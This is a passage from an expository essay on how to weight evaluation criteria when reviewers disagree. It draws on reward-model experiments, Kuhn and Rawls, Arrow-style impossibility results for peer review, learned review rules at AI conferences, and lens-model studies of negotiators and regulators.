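| 25 | 400 | 14.9% | 13.7% | 36.5% | 32.5% |
| 100 | 400 | 5.7% | 5.9% | 29.0% | 17.3% |
| 500 | 2,000 | 3.3% | 5.1% | 26.4% | 16.1% |
| 768 | 2,000 | 2.2% | 0.4% | 22.7% | 1.7% |

With all 768 features, Bradley-Terry training reversed about one unanimous preference in 45, and the new method reversed far fewer. With compressed features, the new method still reversed fewer majority preferences, but Bradley-Terry training reversed fewer unanimous ones in five of the eight tests. The new method was also faster. With all the features, it took 12 minutes and Bradley-Terry training took 50.

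The researchers counted violations on the same comparisons they had used to find the weights. Ranking four statements gives three consecutive comparisons, so 500 topics give about 1,500. A weighted sum can often fit about two random comparisons per feature, which suggests that 768 features could fit many of these rankings even if they followed no pattern. The low violation rates in the last row may therefore not hold for new statements.

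The Bradley-Terry results also depend on the set-up. The researchers kept each weight between −1 and 1 and stopped training after at most 100 steps, which may have added errors. Developers of large reward models usually train the embedding along with the final layer, so their models could reverse unanimous preferences more or less often than these did.

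## Is there a correct weighting, or a fair way to choose one?

Weights can be right or wrong when there is an outcome to test them against. Dawes could compare formulas for selecting graduate students because the students later received grades. The hospital that has to print response A or response B as a leaflet could similarly test a range of leaflets, record how many patients then take their medicine correctly, and find the weights on accuracy and clarity that best predict this number. If B scores higher under those weights, an evaluator who chose A to help patients take their medicine correctly was mistaken.

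In statistics, mathematics can sometimes supply the weight. Adding adjustable parameters to a model never worsens its best fit to existing data, but the extra parameters also fit some of the random error. As Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, points out, scientists who want accurate theories therefore have to balance fit against simplicity. One common method, the Akaike information criterion, ranks models by

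ln L − k

where L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data and k is its number of adjustable parameters. If a model with two parameters has a log-probability of −50 and a model with five has −48, the simpler one wins by −52 to −53. The weight of 1 on each parameter is not a matter of taste. With large samples and under certain assumptions, it corrects for how much a model's fit to existing data overstates its fit to new data.

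The justified weight depends on whether a statistician wants the best predictor or the most probable model. To find the most probable model, the Bayesian information criterion subtracts half the natural logarithm of the number of observations for each parameter, which is about 3.5 with 1,000 observations.

People can therefore use an outcome to set the weights only if they agree that it is the one that matters. Suppose clearer leaflets lead more patients to take their medicine correctly, while more accurate ones lead more patients to notice a rare side effect in time. The hospital can measure how much each criterion contributes to each outcome, but it still has to decide how many correct doses are worth one side effect caught early. Often there is no usable outcome. Nobody learns what a rejected grant proposal would have achieved, and someone who prefers one short story to another isn't making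 a prediction that an outcome could confirm.

### Reasonable disagreement about weights

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argues that scientists who share the same criteria can still reasonably choose different theories, because the criteria are imprecise and often conflict. He lists five: accuracy, consistency (with itself and with other accepted theories), broad scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness in leading to new findings. He agrees with the traditional view that these are the shared basis for choosing between theories.

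His main example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, with the earth at rest, and Copernicus's, with the earth moving around the sun. Accuracy did not decide the choice, because Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, since the physics of the time relied on a stationary earth to explain how stones fall and water pumps work. Simplicity favoured Copernicus in one respect, since he needed one circle per planet to explain the general pattern of the planets' motions and Ptolemy needed two. But calculating a planet's actual position took about as much work in either system.

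Even a single criterion, such as accuracy, can require weighting. The oxygen theory of combustion explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the older phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble each other more than their ores do. Chemists who wanted the more accurate theory had to decide which of these facts mattered more. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argues that an ambiguous criterion can always be split into unambiguous ones. Simplicity in astronomy, for example, splits into economy of mathematics and ease of calculation, but scientists then have to weight the two.

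Kuhn concluded that no single procedure is binding on every rational scientist. Okasha presumes that Kuhn would still reject any procedure that ranks a theory above one that is better on all five criteria.

Astronomers eventually got results that favoured a moving earth, but too late to guide the original choice. Kuhn notes that without other reasons to choose Copernicus's approach, nobody would have made the improvements that later made it more accurate.

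The political philosopher John Rawls made a similar claim about moral and political questions. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he lists several *burdens of judgment*, reasons why careful and sincere people keep disagreeing. One is that people can fully agree on which considerations are relevant but disagree about their weight, and so reach different judgments. Others include conflicting evidence, vague concepts and different life experiences. According to the reference entry *Burdens of judgment* (2015), the burdens also give people a reason not to treat their own moral outlook as sufficient grounds for coercing others who reject it.

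Neither argument shows that all weightings are equally good. Reasonable people can disagree about a question that has a correct answer, as astronomers once did about whether the earth moves. But if Kuhn and Rawls are right, unusual weights are not in themselves a sign of carelessness or bad faith. And when a decision applies to everyone, one side's confidence in its weights is not enough to justify the decision.

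### Can a single reviewer be unbiased?

Carole Lee introduced the term *commensuration bias* for any bias that enters when a reviewer turns criterion scores into an overall score. She argued in 2015 that journals give too much weight to statistical significance, and that grant agencies give too much to sound methods compared with novelty. To call a weight too large, she needed some view of what it should be. For journals, she pointed to the harm done when studies without significant results go unpublished, and for grant agencies, to their own stated goal of funding new ideas.

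Heesen (2022), in *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review*, describes two kinds of bias that anyone could recognize without knowing the right weights. In the first, one criterion decides every comparison, and the others only break ties. In the second, two proposals get identical criterion scores but different overall scores. Two reviewers who each apply their own fixed weights are both unbiased in this sense, even if they disagree about every proposal. Heesen asks whether even one reviewer can avoid both kinds of bias.

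He sets four conditions for the reviewer's combining rule. They come from the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on voting, with criteria in place of voters.

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule produces an overall ranking for every possible combination of criterion scores.
- *Weak Pareto*: a proposal that scores higher than another on every criterion ranks higher overall.
- *No overriding criterion*: no single criterion decides every comparison in which the two proposals score differently on it.
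- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how two proposals rank against each other depends only on their own criterion scores.

The economist Amartya Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem implies that no rule meets all four conditions if there are at least three proposals and nobody can compare scores on different criteria. A rule that meets the first two must therefore either let one criterion override the rest or let the ranking of two proposals depend on other proposals.

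Suppose responses A, B and C score (9, 5), (6, 9) and (8, 4) for accuracy and clarity. If scores on the two criteria are not comparable, stretching or shifting the accuracy scale alone should not change any verdict. Stretching and shifting can turn 9 and 6 into any other two numbers in the same order, so a rule that uses only the scores of A and B must give the same verdict whether A leads on accuracy by 0.1 points, 3 points or 300.

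The rule must then treat every trade-off between accuracy and clarity the same way. If accuracy always wins or clarity always wins, one criterion overrides the other. Otherwise, responses with a trade-off always tie. Then A ties with B and B ties with C, so A must tie with C, even though A is better than C on both criteria. This is why the theorem needs at least three items. The full proof also covers more than two criteria, and rules that treat some pairs of items differently from others.

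Independence is the condition most open to dispute. A reviewer might reasonably rank a genetics proposal above an antibiotics proposal because the agency has several other good antibiotics proposals. Heesen replies that if standing out from the other proposals matters, it should be a criterion with its own score. Once every relevant consideration has a score, there is no good reason to give different overall scores to proposals with identical criterion scores. The NIH likewise tells its reviewers not to compare applications with each other.

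### What a weighted sum assumes

The argument assumes that scores on different criteria cannot be compared. Heesen doubts that reviewers would find it informative to say that two proposals differ more in innovation than in approach, even if they mark both criteria from 1 to 9. He thinks they would say the numbers are more qualitative than that.

A weighted sum makes this kind of comparison. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 mean that 3 points of accuracy count as much as 7 points of clarity. This is why putting clarity on a new scale reversed the verdict on A and B. Heesen accepts that his result would not hold if criteria were comparable to some degree.

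The scales do not provide the comparison, but evaluators can make it, as they do when they set swing weights. In the NIH data, one set of weights explained most of the differences between reviewers' overall scores, which suggests that reviewers may also make the comparison in practice.

The theorem therefore shows that nobody can derive a weighting from the criterion scores alone. Somebody also has to judge how much of one criterion is worth how much of another, and two people can judge this differently without either being biased in Heesen's sense.

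Heesen considers comparisons between reviewers more plausible than comparisons between criteria, because an agency can tell all its reviewers what each score should mean. If reviewers' overall scores are comparable, averaging them, as the NIH does, satisfies all four conditions when they are applied to reviewers instead of criteria. But the problem of weighting the criteria remains, because if the criteria are not comparable, any rule that meets the other conditions lets one criterion override the rest, even when reviewers are comparable.

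### Too many acceptable rules, or none

Okasha had applied Arrow's theorem to the choice between scientific theories a decade earlier. In his version, each criterion, such as accuracy or simplicity, gives a ranking of the theories, and a rule combines the rankings. Kuhn's difficulty was that too many rules were acceptable. If Arrow's conditions are reasonable for theory choice, no rule is acceptable, which is a more serious threat to the idea that scientists choose rationally.

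Okasha considers several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The theorem applies only to choices among three or more theories, and Kuhn's examples involve only two, but scientists often compare more than two, as when they choose between climate models. A strict empiricist might let fit to the data override everything else and use simplicity only to break ties, but that would reward theories for fitting random errors in the data.

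The most promising solution is to use more information than rankings. Sen showed that scoring each criterion numerically is not enough if the scales are unrelated, but it is enough if they can be compared in certain ways. For example, if every criterion has a true zero and no negative scores, percentage differences can be compared across criteria. A scientist can then say that one theory has 10% less scope than another but is 15% more accurate.

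One rule raises each criterion score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. It needs only a meaningful zero for each criterion, not a common unit across criteria. If an evaluator marks clarity out of 100 instead of 10, every response's product grows by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. Heesen does not think this helps with grants, because it is unclear what a proposal with zero innovation would be. Even where the rule does help, it doesn't settle which weights to use. Okasha concludes that escaping Arrow's problem brings back Kuhn's, in which there are many acceptable rules and no way to choose between them.

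Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, reaches a similar result with verbal grades. If scientists grade every theory on every criterion with the same words, such as "Good" and "Fair", infinitely many rules satisfy conditions similar to Arrow's. Boyer-Kassem favours one called Majority Judgment, which gives each theory its median grade and settles ties using the grades on either side of the median.

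| Criterion | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good | Good |
| Consistency | Good | Bad |
| Simplicity | Fair | Very Good |

With equal weights, both theories have a median of "Good", and Ptolemy's theory wins the tie-break because its other two grades are closer together. If simplicity counts twice, Copernicus's theory wins because its middle grades are higher. The shared grades make it possible to combine the criteria, but the winner still depends on how much weight simplicity gets.

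### Do all combinations of scores have to be possible?

Morreau rejects a different part of the argument, the requirement that a rule should handle every combination of rankings. How well a theory fits the data depends on what the data turn out to be. But if one theory is simpler than another, it is necessarily simpler, so a rule for choosing between them never has to handle rankings that reverse their order on simplicity.

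This rules out most of the combinations of rankings that Arrow's theorem assumes are possible. Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways, counting ties, so two criteria give more than 2.2 billion combinations. In one example from Morreau's simplified model of science, the simplicity ranking of seven theories is fixed and there are only 511 possible sets of data, so at most 511 combinations can arise.

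Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, concedes that he had overlooked this point, but replies that it does not remove the threat. Arrow's result also holds for many smaller sets of combinations, and nobody had settled whether it holds when one criterion's ranking is fixed and the other's can vary freely. He reports a partial answer from the economist John Weymark, which is that some rule satisfies the remaining conditions if neither criterion allows ties. But for at least one pair among any three theories, a single criterion always decides.

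Morreau also proves a version of the theorem that holds even if each theory's simplicity is fixed, as long as different sets of theories produce a wide enough range of rankings. This matters for any rule that has to work on new items. A grant agency receives different proposals every year, and a reward model has to score new responses. Heesen adds that reviewers' scores are partly subjective, so unexpected combinations can always turn up. Morreau's objection is therefore stronger for a choice among a few known theories than for a general rule of evaluation.

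### Prescribing a rule

If argument cannot settle the weights, an institution can prescribe them. The organizers of the 2013 AAAI conference asked reviewers to score papers from 1 to 6 on eight criteria, including technical quality, clarity, novelty and potential impact. They wanted to favour exciting but imperfect papers over safe but solid ones, so they gave reviewers detailed instructions for turning the scores into a recommendation. A paper deserved a "strong accept" if it had a 5 or 6 on at least one criterion and no 1 on any.

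Under this rule, a clearly written paper that was below average in every other respect could earn a strong accept. Many reviewers ignored the instructions. In *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, Ritesh Noothigattu, Nihar Shah and Ariel Procaccia take this as evidence that writing such a rule by hand is difficult, because the rule has to cover every combination of eight scores.

### Learning a rule from the reviewers

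Noothigattu and colleagues propose learning a common rule from the reviews, as the studies of AAAI 2022 and ICLR 2026 later did. The rule takes a review's criterion scores and returns a recommendation, which must never fall when a criterion score rises. The conference finds the rule that comes closest to what reviewers recommended and replaces their recommendations with the rule's. Reviewers still score each paper on criteria such as novelty and clarity, but the common rule determines how much each criterion counts.

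To find the closest rule, the conference needs a measure of distance. If reviewer i gives paper a the criterion scores xᵢₐ and the recommendation yᵢₐ, the L(p,q) loss is

L(p,q) = [ Σᵢ ( Σₐ |yᵢₐ − f(xᵢₐ)|^p )^(q/p) ]^(1/q)

The inner sum combines the gaps between the rule and one reviewer's recommendations, and the outer sum combines the totals for all reviewers. A larger p gives more importance to a reviewer's largest gaps, and a larger q gives more importance to the reviewers who disagree most with the rule. L(1,1) adds up all the gaps, and L(2,2) is equivalent to least squares.

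There is no outcome that shows which p and q are best, so the researchers choose them by three requirements, or axioms.

- *Consensus*: if every reviewer gives a paper the same recommendation, the rule gives it that recommendation too.
- *Efficiency*: if one paper's recommendations, sorted from highest to lowest, are each at least as high as another's, its result is at least as high.
- *Strategyproofness*: no reviewer can bring the results closer to their own opinions by misreporting their recommendations.

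They state these requirements for an idealized case in which every reviewer reads every paper and all reviewers give a paper the same criterion scores. The reviewers can then disagree only about how to combine those scores. The researchers prove that L(p,q) meets all three requirements only when p and q are both 1.

### Why the result is a median

In the idealized case, the rule assigns one number to each paper, and L(1,1) picks the number with the smallest total distance from the reviewers' recommendations. Moving the number slightly toward the side with more recommendations reduces the total, so the total is smallest at the median. With an even number of reviewers, the method takes the lower of the two middle values.

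A median is strategyproof because reviewers gain nothing by exaggerating. If a reviewer's honest score for a paper is above the median, raising that score further does not change the median.

Other values of p and q fail for different reasons. If q is greater than 1, reviewers can gain by exaggerating. For example, if two reviewers recommend 1 and 0 for a single paper, the result is 0.5. If the first reviewer reports 2 instead, the result becomes 1, as that reviewer wanted.

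If q is 1 and p is between 1 and infinity, efficiency fails. Suppose three reviewers give two papers the recommendations (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Each paper gets two zeros, but the first also gets a 2 and the second only a 1, so the first should do at least as well. L(2,1) treats each reviewer as a point in the plane and finds the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to all three. That point is about (0.25, 0.30), so the second paper wins. If the first reviewer had given the first paper a 1 instead of a 2, both papers would have received 0.21. Moving a reviewer farther away changes the direction of their pull on the result but not its strength, and here the change helps the second paper more.

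If q is 1 and p is infinite, only each reviewer's largest gap counts, and consensus fails. When two reviewers recommend (0, 1) and (2, 1), they agree that the second paper deserves a 1. But smaller gaps don't add to the loss, so several results tie for the lowest loss, and the method's tie-breaking rule gives the second paper 0.5.

Taking the median of the evaluators' totals can also produce a different winner from averaging their weights. The three evaluators with accuracy weights of 0.58, 0.58 and 0.10 give A totals of 7.32, 7.32 and 5.40, and B totals of 7.26, 7.26 and 8.70. A wins with a median of 7.32 to B's 7.26, whereas averaging the weights put B ahead. The third evaluator's strong preference for B doesn't affect the medians.

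### The test on IJCAI 2017

Noothigattu and colleagues applied L(1,1) to 9,197 reviews of 2,380 papers from IJCAI 2017, another AI conference. Its reviewers scored originality, relevance, significance, writing and technical quality from 1 to 10. The researchers learned the common rule, applied it to every review and gave each paper the median of its new recommendations. They then selected 649 papers, the same number the conference had accepted from this dataset.

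The two selections overlapped by 79.2%, so the learned rule would have replaced about 135 of the accepted papers. The researchers believe their selection is better because it reflects the whole community's opinion, but the overlap alone can't show this. Reviewers' weights also don't explain all of the difference, because conferences usually average a paper's recommendations instead of taking the median, and a committee may consider more than the scores.

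Reviewers' recommendations differed from the rule's by 0.47 points on average. This is a close fit, but the rule is very flexible. Five criteria with ten levels each allow 100,000 combinations of scores, and the only restriction on the rule is that its recommendation never falls when a score rises.

A learned rule also keeps any priorities that most reviewers share, including ones the organizers consider mistaken. If most reviewers prefer safe papers to exciting ones, the rule will rank safe papers higher, and the AAAI 2013 organizers were trying to counteract this preference. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a conference could learn separate rules for different groups, such as theoretical and applied researchers, but that would again mean judging papers by different weights.

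### The case against the learned rule

The organizers of AAAI 2022 used the method to flag unusual reviews. In *No Agreement Without Loss*, Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022) later questioned whether anyone should use it in practice. Their first objection is that the median ignores too much. A paper with recommendations of 8, 8, 3 and 8 gets the same result as one with 8, 8, 9 and 8. A paper with 3, 1 and 4 also gets the same result as one with 2, 3 and 9, although two of the three reviewers prefer the second.

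They propose a stricter form of efficiency, under which a paper must get a higher result than another if, when each paper's recommendations are sorted, its own are never lower and at least one is higher. L(p,q) satisfies this in the idealized case whenever p and q are equal and greater than 1, as with least squares. But they prove that no method can satisfy it along with consensus and strategyproofness if small changes in the recommendations always lead to small changes in the results, so a conference has to choose between responding to every reviewer and preventing manipulation.

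The second objection concerns the idealized case, in which all reviewers give a paper the same criterion scores. The result is then the median of their recommendations whatever those scores are, so the proof that p and q should be 1 uses no information about how papers did on each criterion. In real reviews the criterion scores differ, and Barceló and colleagues show that all three requirements can then fail for any finite p and q.

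Here is an example with one criterion in which consensus fails under L(1,1).

| | Paper a: criterion score | Paper a: recommendation | Paper b: criterion score | Paper b: recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Reviewer 2 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

Both reviewers recommend a 7 for paper b. But the common rule can't give a criterion score of 5 a higher recommendation than a criterion score of 6, so it gives both scores a 5. Paper b's new recommendations are therefore 5 and 7, whose lower median is 5. This is not clearly a fault, since the method is meant to overrule reviewers whose standards differ. Barceló and colleagues therefore revise the requirements to take criterion scores into account. Consensus then holds again for all finite p and q, and efficiency holds for L(1,1), but their stricter form of efficiency still fails.

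Strategyproofness fails more seriously. In the next example, again with one criterion, three reviewers all recommend a 5 for paper a.

| | Paper a: criterion score | Paper b: criterion score | Paper b: recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 3 | 5.99 | 8 |
| Reviewer 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Reviewer 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Two reviewers recommended a 5 for a paper that they scored at 6, so the rule can't turn a score of 5.99 into a recommendation above 5 without contradicting them. It therefore lowers reviewer 1's recommendation for paper b from 8 to 5, which makes the median for b 5. If reviewer 1 raises the criterion score from 5.99 to 6.01, the conflict disappears, the rule keeps the recommendation of 8, and the median jumps to 8. Reviewers who mark in whole points can't make such a small change, but their scores can still fall on either side of a similar conflict. Barceló and colleagues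 also warn that a small random change in one paper's scores can significantly alter the result for an unrelated paper. The method is intended to make peer review less arbitrary, but these effects could introduce a new kind of arbitrariness.

These failures occur even with a single criterion, so they come from this method of learning a rule, not from the difficulty of weighting several criteria. Barceló and colleagues sketch an alternative that fits a separate weighted sum to each reviewer, combines the reviewers' weights into one set, and applies that set to each paper's combined criterion scores. Small changes in scores then cause only small changes in results when p and q are greater than 1. The stricter form of efficiency also holds, as long as every criterion matters to at least one reviewer.

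But the alternative gives up consensus, because a weighted sum can't match every recommendation exactly. Reviewers can also still gain by misreporting. The alternative needs enough reviews from each person to estimate their weights, which is why Noothigattu and colleagues had decided against separate rules. Only seven of the 1,725 reviewers in the IJCAI data reviewed more than eight papers.

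## Can verdicts be reconciled by negotiating the criteria alone?

The accuracy-minded and clarity-minded evaluators agree that response A scores 9 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, and that response B scores 6 and 9. Neither response scores higher on both criteria, so the verdict depends on the weights, which the evaluators can't derive from the criteria or the scores. Kuhn and Rawls both thought that reasonable people often end up in this position.

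Discussing the criteria can help when evaluators disagree for reasons other than their weights. For example, they may mean different things by "helpful", or they may score the same criterion differently, which accounts for most of the variance between NIH grant reviewers. Evaluators who understand each other and differ only in their weights are harder to help. They may try to reach a shared verdict by changing the criteria without discussing the weights.

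### Four ways to change the criteria

The evaluators could drop a criterion, split one into parts, redefine one, or set a minimum score. The table shows A's lead over B after each change, with the weights rescaled to add up to 1.

| Change | A's lead, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | A's lead, weights 0.4 and 0.6 | Shared verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | −1.20 | None |
| Drop clarity | 3.00 | 3.00 | A |
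| Drop accuracy | −4.00 | −4.00 | B |
| Split accuracy in three, each part keeping the full weight | 2.13 | 0.67 | A |
| Split clarity in two, each part keeping the full weight | −0.23 | −2.25 | B |
| Redefine clarity so that A scores 8 | 1.80 | 0.60 | A |
| Redefine accuracy so that B scores 8 | −0.50 | −2.00 | B |
| Require at least 7 for accuracy | B fails | B fails | A |
| Require at least 6 for clarity | A fails | A fails | B |

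Dropping a criterion sets its weight to zero, which requires a larger concession from the losing side than openly negotiating the weights would. The evaluator who favors clarity would choose A at any accuracy weight above 4/7, but dropping clarity raises that weight to 1.

Splitting a criterion doesn't change the verdict if the evaluators also divide its weight. Suppose they replace clarity with "plain wording" and "logical order", and each response gets its old clarity score on both. If accuracy keeps its weight of 0.7 and the two parts get 0.15 each, the accuracy-minded evaluator still prefers A by 0.9. But people tend to give the parts more weight in total than they gave the whole, which decision analysts call *splitting bias*. If each part keeps the full 0.3, clarity's share of the total weight rises from 30% to 46%, and B wins. For the clarity-minded evaluator, splitting accuracy into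 two parts that each keep its full weight produces a tie, and splitting it into three puts A ahead. In a rubric that gives every line the same number of points, the author sets the weights by deciding how many lines to write about each subject.

Redefining a criterion changes the scores but not the weights. The evaluators might decide that "clear" means clear to a pharmacist, which could raise A's clarity score from 5 to 8. Or they might count only errors that could harm a patient, which could raise B's accuracy score from 6 to 8. If the evaluators share a purpose, they can use it to justify one of these definitions over the other. For example, if patients will read the text, clarity to pharmacists is the wrong test, whichever response it favours.

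The evaluators could also agree without changing the criteria or the weights. If the writer of A can raise its clarity score above 7 without making it less accurate, both will prefer A.

Requiring at least 7 for accuracy settles the case in A's favor, because B scores only 6, and both evaluators can keep their weights and scores. But any minimum above 6 and up to 9 excludes only B, while a minimum of 6 excludes neither response. Once the evaluators know the scores, choosing a minimum of 7 instead of 6 amounts to choosing A as the winner instead of leaving the dispute open. The evaluator who favors clarity could just as well propose a minimum of 6 for clarity, which excludes A.

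Each of the four kinds of change can favour either response, so anyone who has seen the scores can propose the version that produces the verdict they want.

### Agreeing before the cases are known

The same changes can reconcile people if they agree on them in advance. Someone who supports a minimum accuracy of 7 for all future leaflets doesn't know which ones it will exclude, so they need a reason that applies to every leaflet, such as that patients may act on a serious error however clearly the leaflet is written.

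Agreeing on weights in advance also spreads the losses between evaluators. Suppose accuracy and clarity are uncorrelated and vary equally, and the two evaluators agree to judge all future pairs by the average of their weights, 0.55 and 0.45. By the angle formula, the average contradicts each evaluator's own verdict on about 9% of pairs, whereas using one evaluator's weights would contradict the other's verdict on 18%. The average weights put B ahead of A by 0.15, so the accuracy-minded evaluator loses this comparison but could have accepted the arrangement before seeing it.

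However, evaluators who make such an agreement have settled how to combine the criteria, not just the criteria themselves. A minimum score also leaves many cases unresolved. If B scored 7 for accuracy instead of 6, both responses would pass, and the evaluators would disagree again. One would score A 0.2 higher than B, and the other would score A 1.6 lower.

### When weights converge but verdicts do not

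People may still disagree after their weights converge. In 1965 Kenneth Hammond, the psychologist who later worked on the Denver bullet dispute, proposed studying some conflicts as differences in how people use information, leaving aside their motives. *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm* (Dhami and Olsson, 2008) reviews the experiments that Hammond, Berndt Brehmer and others based on this idea.

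In the standard experiment, two people train separately to predict some quantity from several pieces of information, or *cues*, which correspond to criterion scores. The training teaches them to rely on different cues. The experimenter then brings them together, without telling them that they learned different things, and gives them a new set of problems. For each problem, they make separate judgments and then share them. If they disagree, they discuss the problem until they reach a joint judgment, and then each privately records a revised judgment. If the task has a correct answer, the experimenter reveals it.

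During these experiments, the two people's weights moved closer together, but their judgments became less consistent, so they disagreed almost as much as before. People gave up their old way of judging faster than they learned to apply a new one compatible with their partner's.

The *lens model equation*, named after a theory of how people perceive the world through imperfect cues, separates the two effects. Without a residual term that Doherty and colleagues describe as usually small enough to ignore, it is

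agreement = G × R₁ × R₂

Agreement is the correlation between the two people's judgments. G is the correlation their judgments would have if both applied their weights perfectly, so it measures how similar the weights are in practice. R₁ and R₂ measure each person's consistency, which is the correlation between their actual judgments and the ones their weights predict.

Suppose two people start with different weights and a G of 0.7, and each has a consistency of 0.95. Their agreement is 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.63. After much discussion they adopt identical weights, which raises G to 1, but they apply the new weights less reliably, and their consistency falls to 0.8. Their agreement is now 1 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If their judgments are normally distributed, they rank about 28% of pairs differently both before and after, by Sheppard's formula. If their consistency had stayed at 0.95, they would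 have differed on only 14%.

Hammond and a colleague used the term *false disagreement* for cases where people agree in principle but disagree in practice because they judge inconsistently. The opposite, *false agreement*, occurs when inconsistency hides a real difference in weights. Brehmer thought that inconsistency could also make a conflict harder to resolve, because people who can't find a systematic difference between their own judgments and someone else's look for another explanation, and may decide that the other person has hidden motives.

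Low consistency is common outside the laboratory too. Doherty and a co-author asked 16 managers of insurance agencies to judge job candidates from profiles with 66 pieces of information each. The managers' consistency ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. Even if two managers had identical weights and both reached 0.70, their agreement would be only 0.49. These figures probably understate consistency, because the researchers had to estimate a formula with up to 66 weights from 200 profiles per manager.

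Pairs agreed more when the cues were correlated, even though their weights changed less. Correlation between criteria brings differently weighted totals closer together in the same way. For the accuracy-minded and clarity-minded evaluators, G is 0.84 if accuracy and clarity are uncorrelated and 0.98 if their correlation is 0.8, even though neither evaluator's weights change.

The experiments also suggest that people changed their weights mainly to become more accurate. When the cues predicted the correct answers well, a person with poor weights learned from a partner who had the best ones. When nobody revealed the answers, pairs sometimes compromised, which reduced conflict without any visible loss of accuracy. Disagreements about style or values resemble the second case more closely, since there may be no correct answer to reveal.

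The participants had learned their weights during the experiment and had no stake in them. Someone who has cared about accuracy for years may be less willing to change their weights, but might also apply new ones more steadily. Part of the measured fall in consistency may have come from the method, because a single formula fits badly when a person's weights are still changing. Brehmer did report in 1976 that many of the laboratory findings also held for real tasks. According to Dhami and Olsson, research of this kind then declined sharply.

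### Showing people their own weights

People who want to negotiate over weights need to know their own, and they often describe them badly. In a study of university salaries that Doherty co-wrote, 42 faculty members assigned salaries to profiles of their colleagues. Forty also stated how much weight they gave each factor. For all 40, weights estimated from their earlier choices predicted their new choices better than their stated weights did.

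People seem to be better at recognizing their weights than at describing them. In another of Doherty's studies, 40 accounting students rated 160 hypothetical job offers on 19 attributes. Eleven of the students later tried to find their own estimated weights in a table of all 40 sets, and seven succeeded. Random guessing would succeed about once in 40 attempts.

Hammond and Brehmer developed a computer program, POLICY, that let people in a dispute see their weights, compare them, and try out changes to find out how much disagreement would remain. Researchers call this kind of information *cognitive feedback*.

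Balke, Hammond and Meyer tested this in 1973 with negotiators from a bitter three-month strike at Dow Chemical. According to Doherty and colleagues, three negotiators from the union and three from management re-enacted the talks in pairs. Both sides agreed that four issues had mattered: the length of the contract, the wage increase, the number and use of operators, and how many strikers the company would recall. Each issue had five possible levels, which made 625 possible contracts. The negotiators rated 25 of these on a seven-point scale from rejection to acceptance, stated their own weights for the four issues, and guessed their counterpart's.

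The negotiators' stated weights did not closely match the weights in their ratings. After years of dealing with each other, they were confident that they understood their counterparts' priorities, but they were wrong. Some of the negotiators then saw graphs of the weights behind the ratings. All the negotiators rated the contracts again, and each pair tried to agree on a rating for every contract. Dhami and Olsson cite the study as evidence that feedback can help reduce conflict faster. The evidence is weak because there were only three pairs and the real strike was already over. The two sides also presumably wanted opposite things on wages, and showing people their weights does not remove a conflict of interest.

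A later case bears more directly on whether shared criteria are enough. The US agency that regulates truck safety noticed that companies were paying different fines for identical violations, depending on the region and the investigator. The law already specified the criteria, such as culpability and past conduct. In 2005, investigators from across the country met and independently set fines for a set of cases. A team that included one of Doherty's co-authors estimated each investigator's weights and showed them to the group. The investigators were surprised by how much they disagreed and had not known that they weighted the criteria differently.

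After several rounds of discussion and field testing, the investigators agreed on a shared formula, which the agency built into software for all of them to use. This deals with both problems in the lens model equation, because the shared formula raises G to 1 and the software applies it with perfect consistency. The investigators can then disagree only about the scores, such as how culpable a company was. Doherty and colleagues do not say how much the variation in fines fell. But the investigators had the same criteria from the start and still needed to agree on weights.

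In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to compare 16 values in pairs, such as truthfulness and privacy, and built a ranking from each model's answers. They inferred a second ranking from each model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. Then they put the model's stated ranking into its instructions and presented the dilemmas again. A few small models made choices that fitted their stated ranking better, but many models, including the Claude models, made choices that fitted it worse. Earlier work found that such instructions helped much more with three values than with six.

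The comparison with people is loose, because the models received the ranking they had stated rather than the one behind their choices. A ranking also doesn't show how much more one value matters than another.

### Voting on the criteria or on the verdict

A group might try to avoid negotiation by voting on one criterion at a time. Suppose three evaluators are deciding whether a hospital should print a leaflet, and all accept the rule that it must be both accurate enough and clear enough.

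| | Accurate enough? | Clear enough? | Print it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority thinks the leaflet is accurate enough, and a majority thinks it is clear enough. By the rule everyone accepts, the hospital should print it. But if the evaluators vote directly on printing it, they reject it by two to one, even though each evaluator's answers are consistent and all three combine the criteria in the same way.

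The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that other voting methods can't fully solve this problem. If a method accepts any consistent set of answers from each voter, gives every voter the same influence, treats every question the same way, and always answers every question, it will sometimes give answers that contradict each other.

The group therefore has to choose between voting on the criteria and voting on the verdict. If it votes on the criteria, it can explain its verdict, but may have to accept one that most members reject. If it votes on the verdict, most members get the outcome they want, but the group may have no consistent reasons for it. AI developers face the same choice when several people assess each response. They can take the majority's answer on each line of a rubric and compute the verdict from those answers, or they can ask each person for an overall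 verdict and take the majority.

Averaging scores avoids the contradiction if everyone uses the same weighted sum, because the average of the totals then equals the total of the average scores. With different weights, the contradiction can return. Suppose one evaluator cares only about accuracy and thinks B leads by 2 points on accuracy and trails by 2 on clarity. Another cares only about clarity and thinks B trails by 2 on accuracy and leads by 2 on clarity. Both prefer B by 2 points, but when their scores are averaged, the two responses tie on both criteria.

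### What deliberation changes

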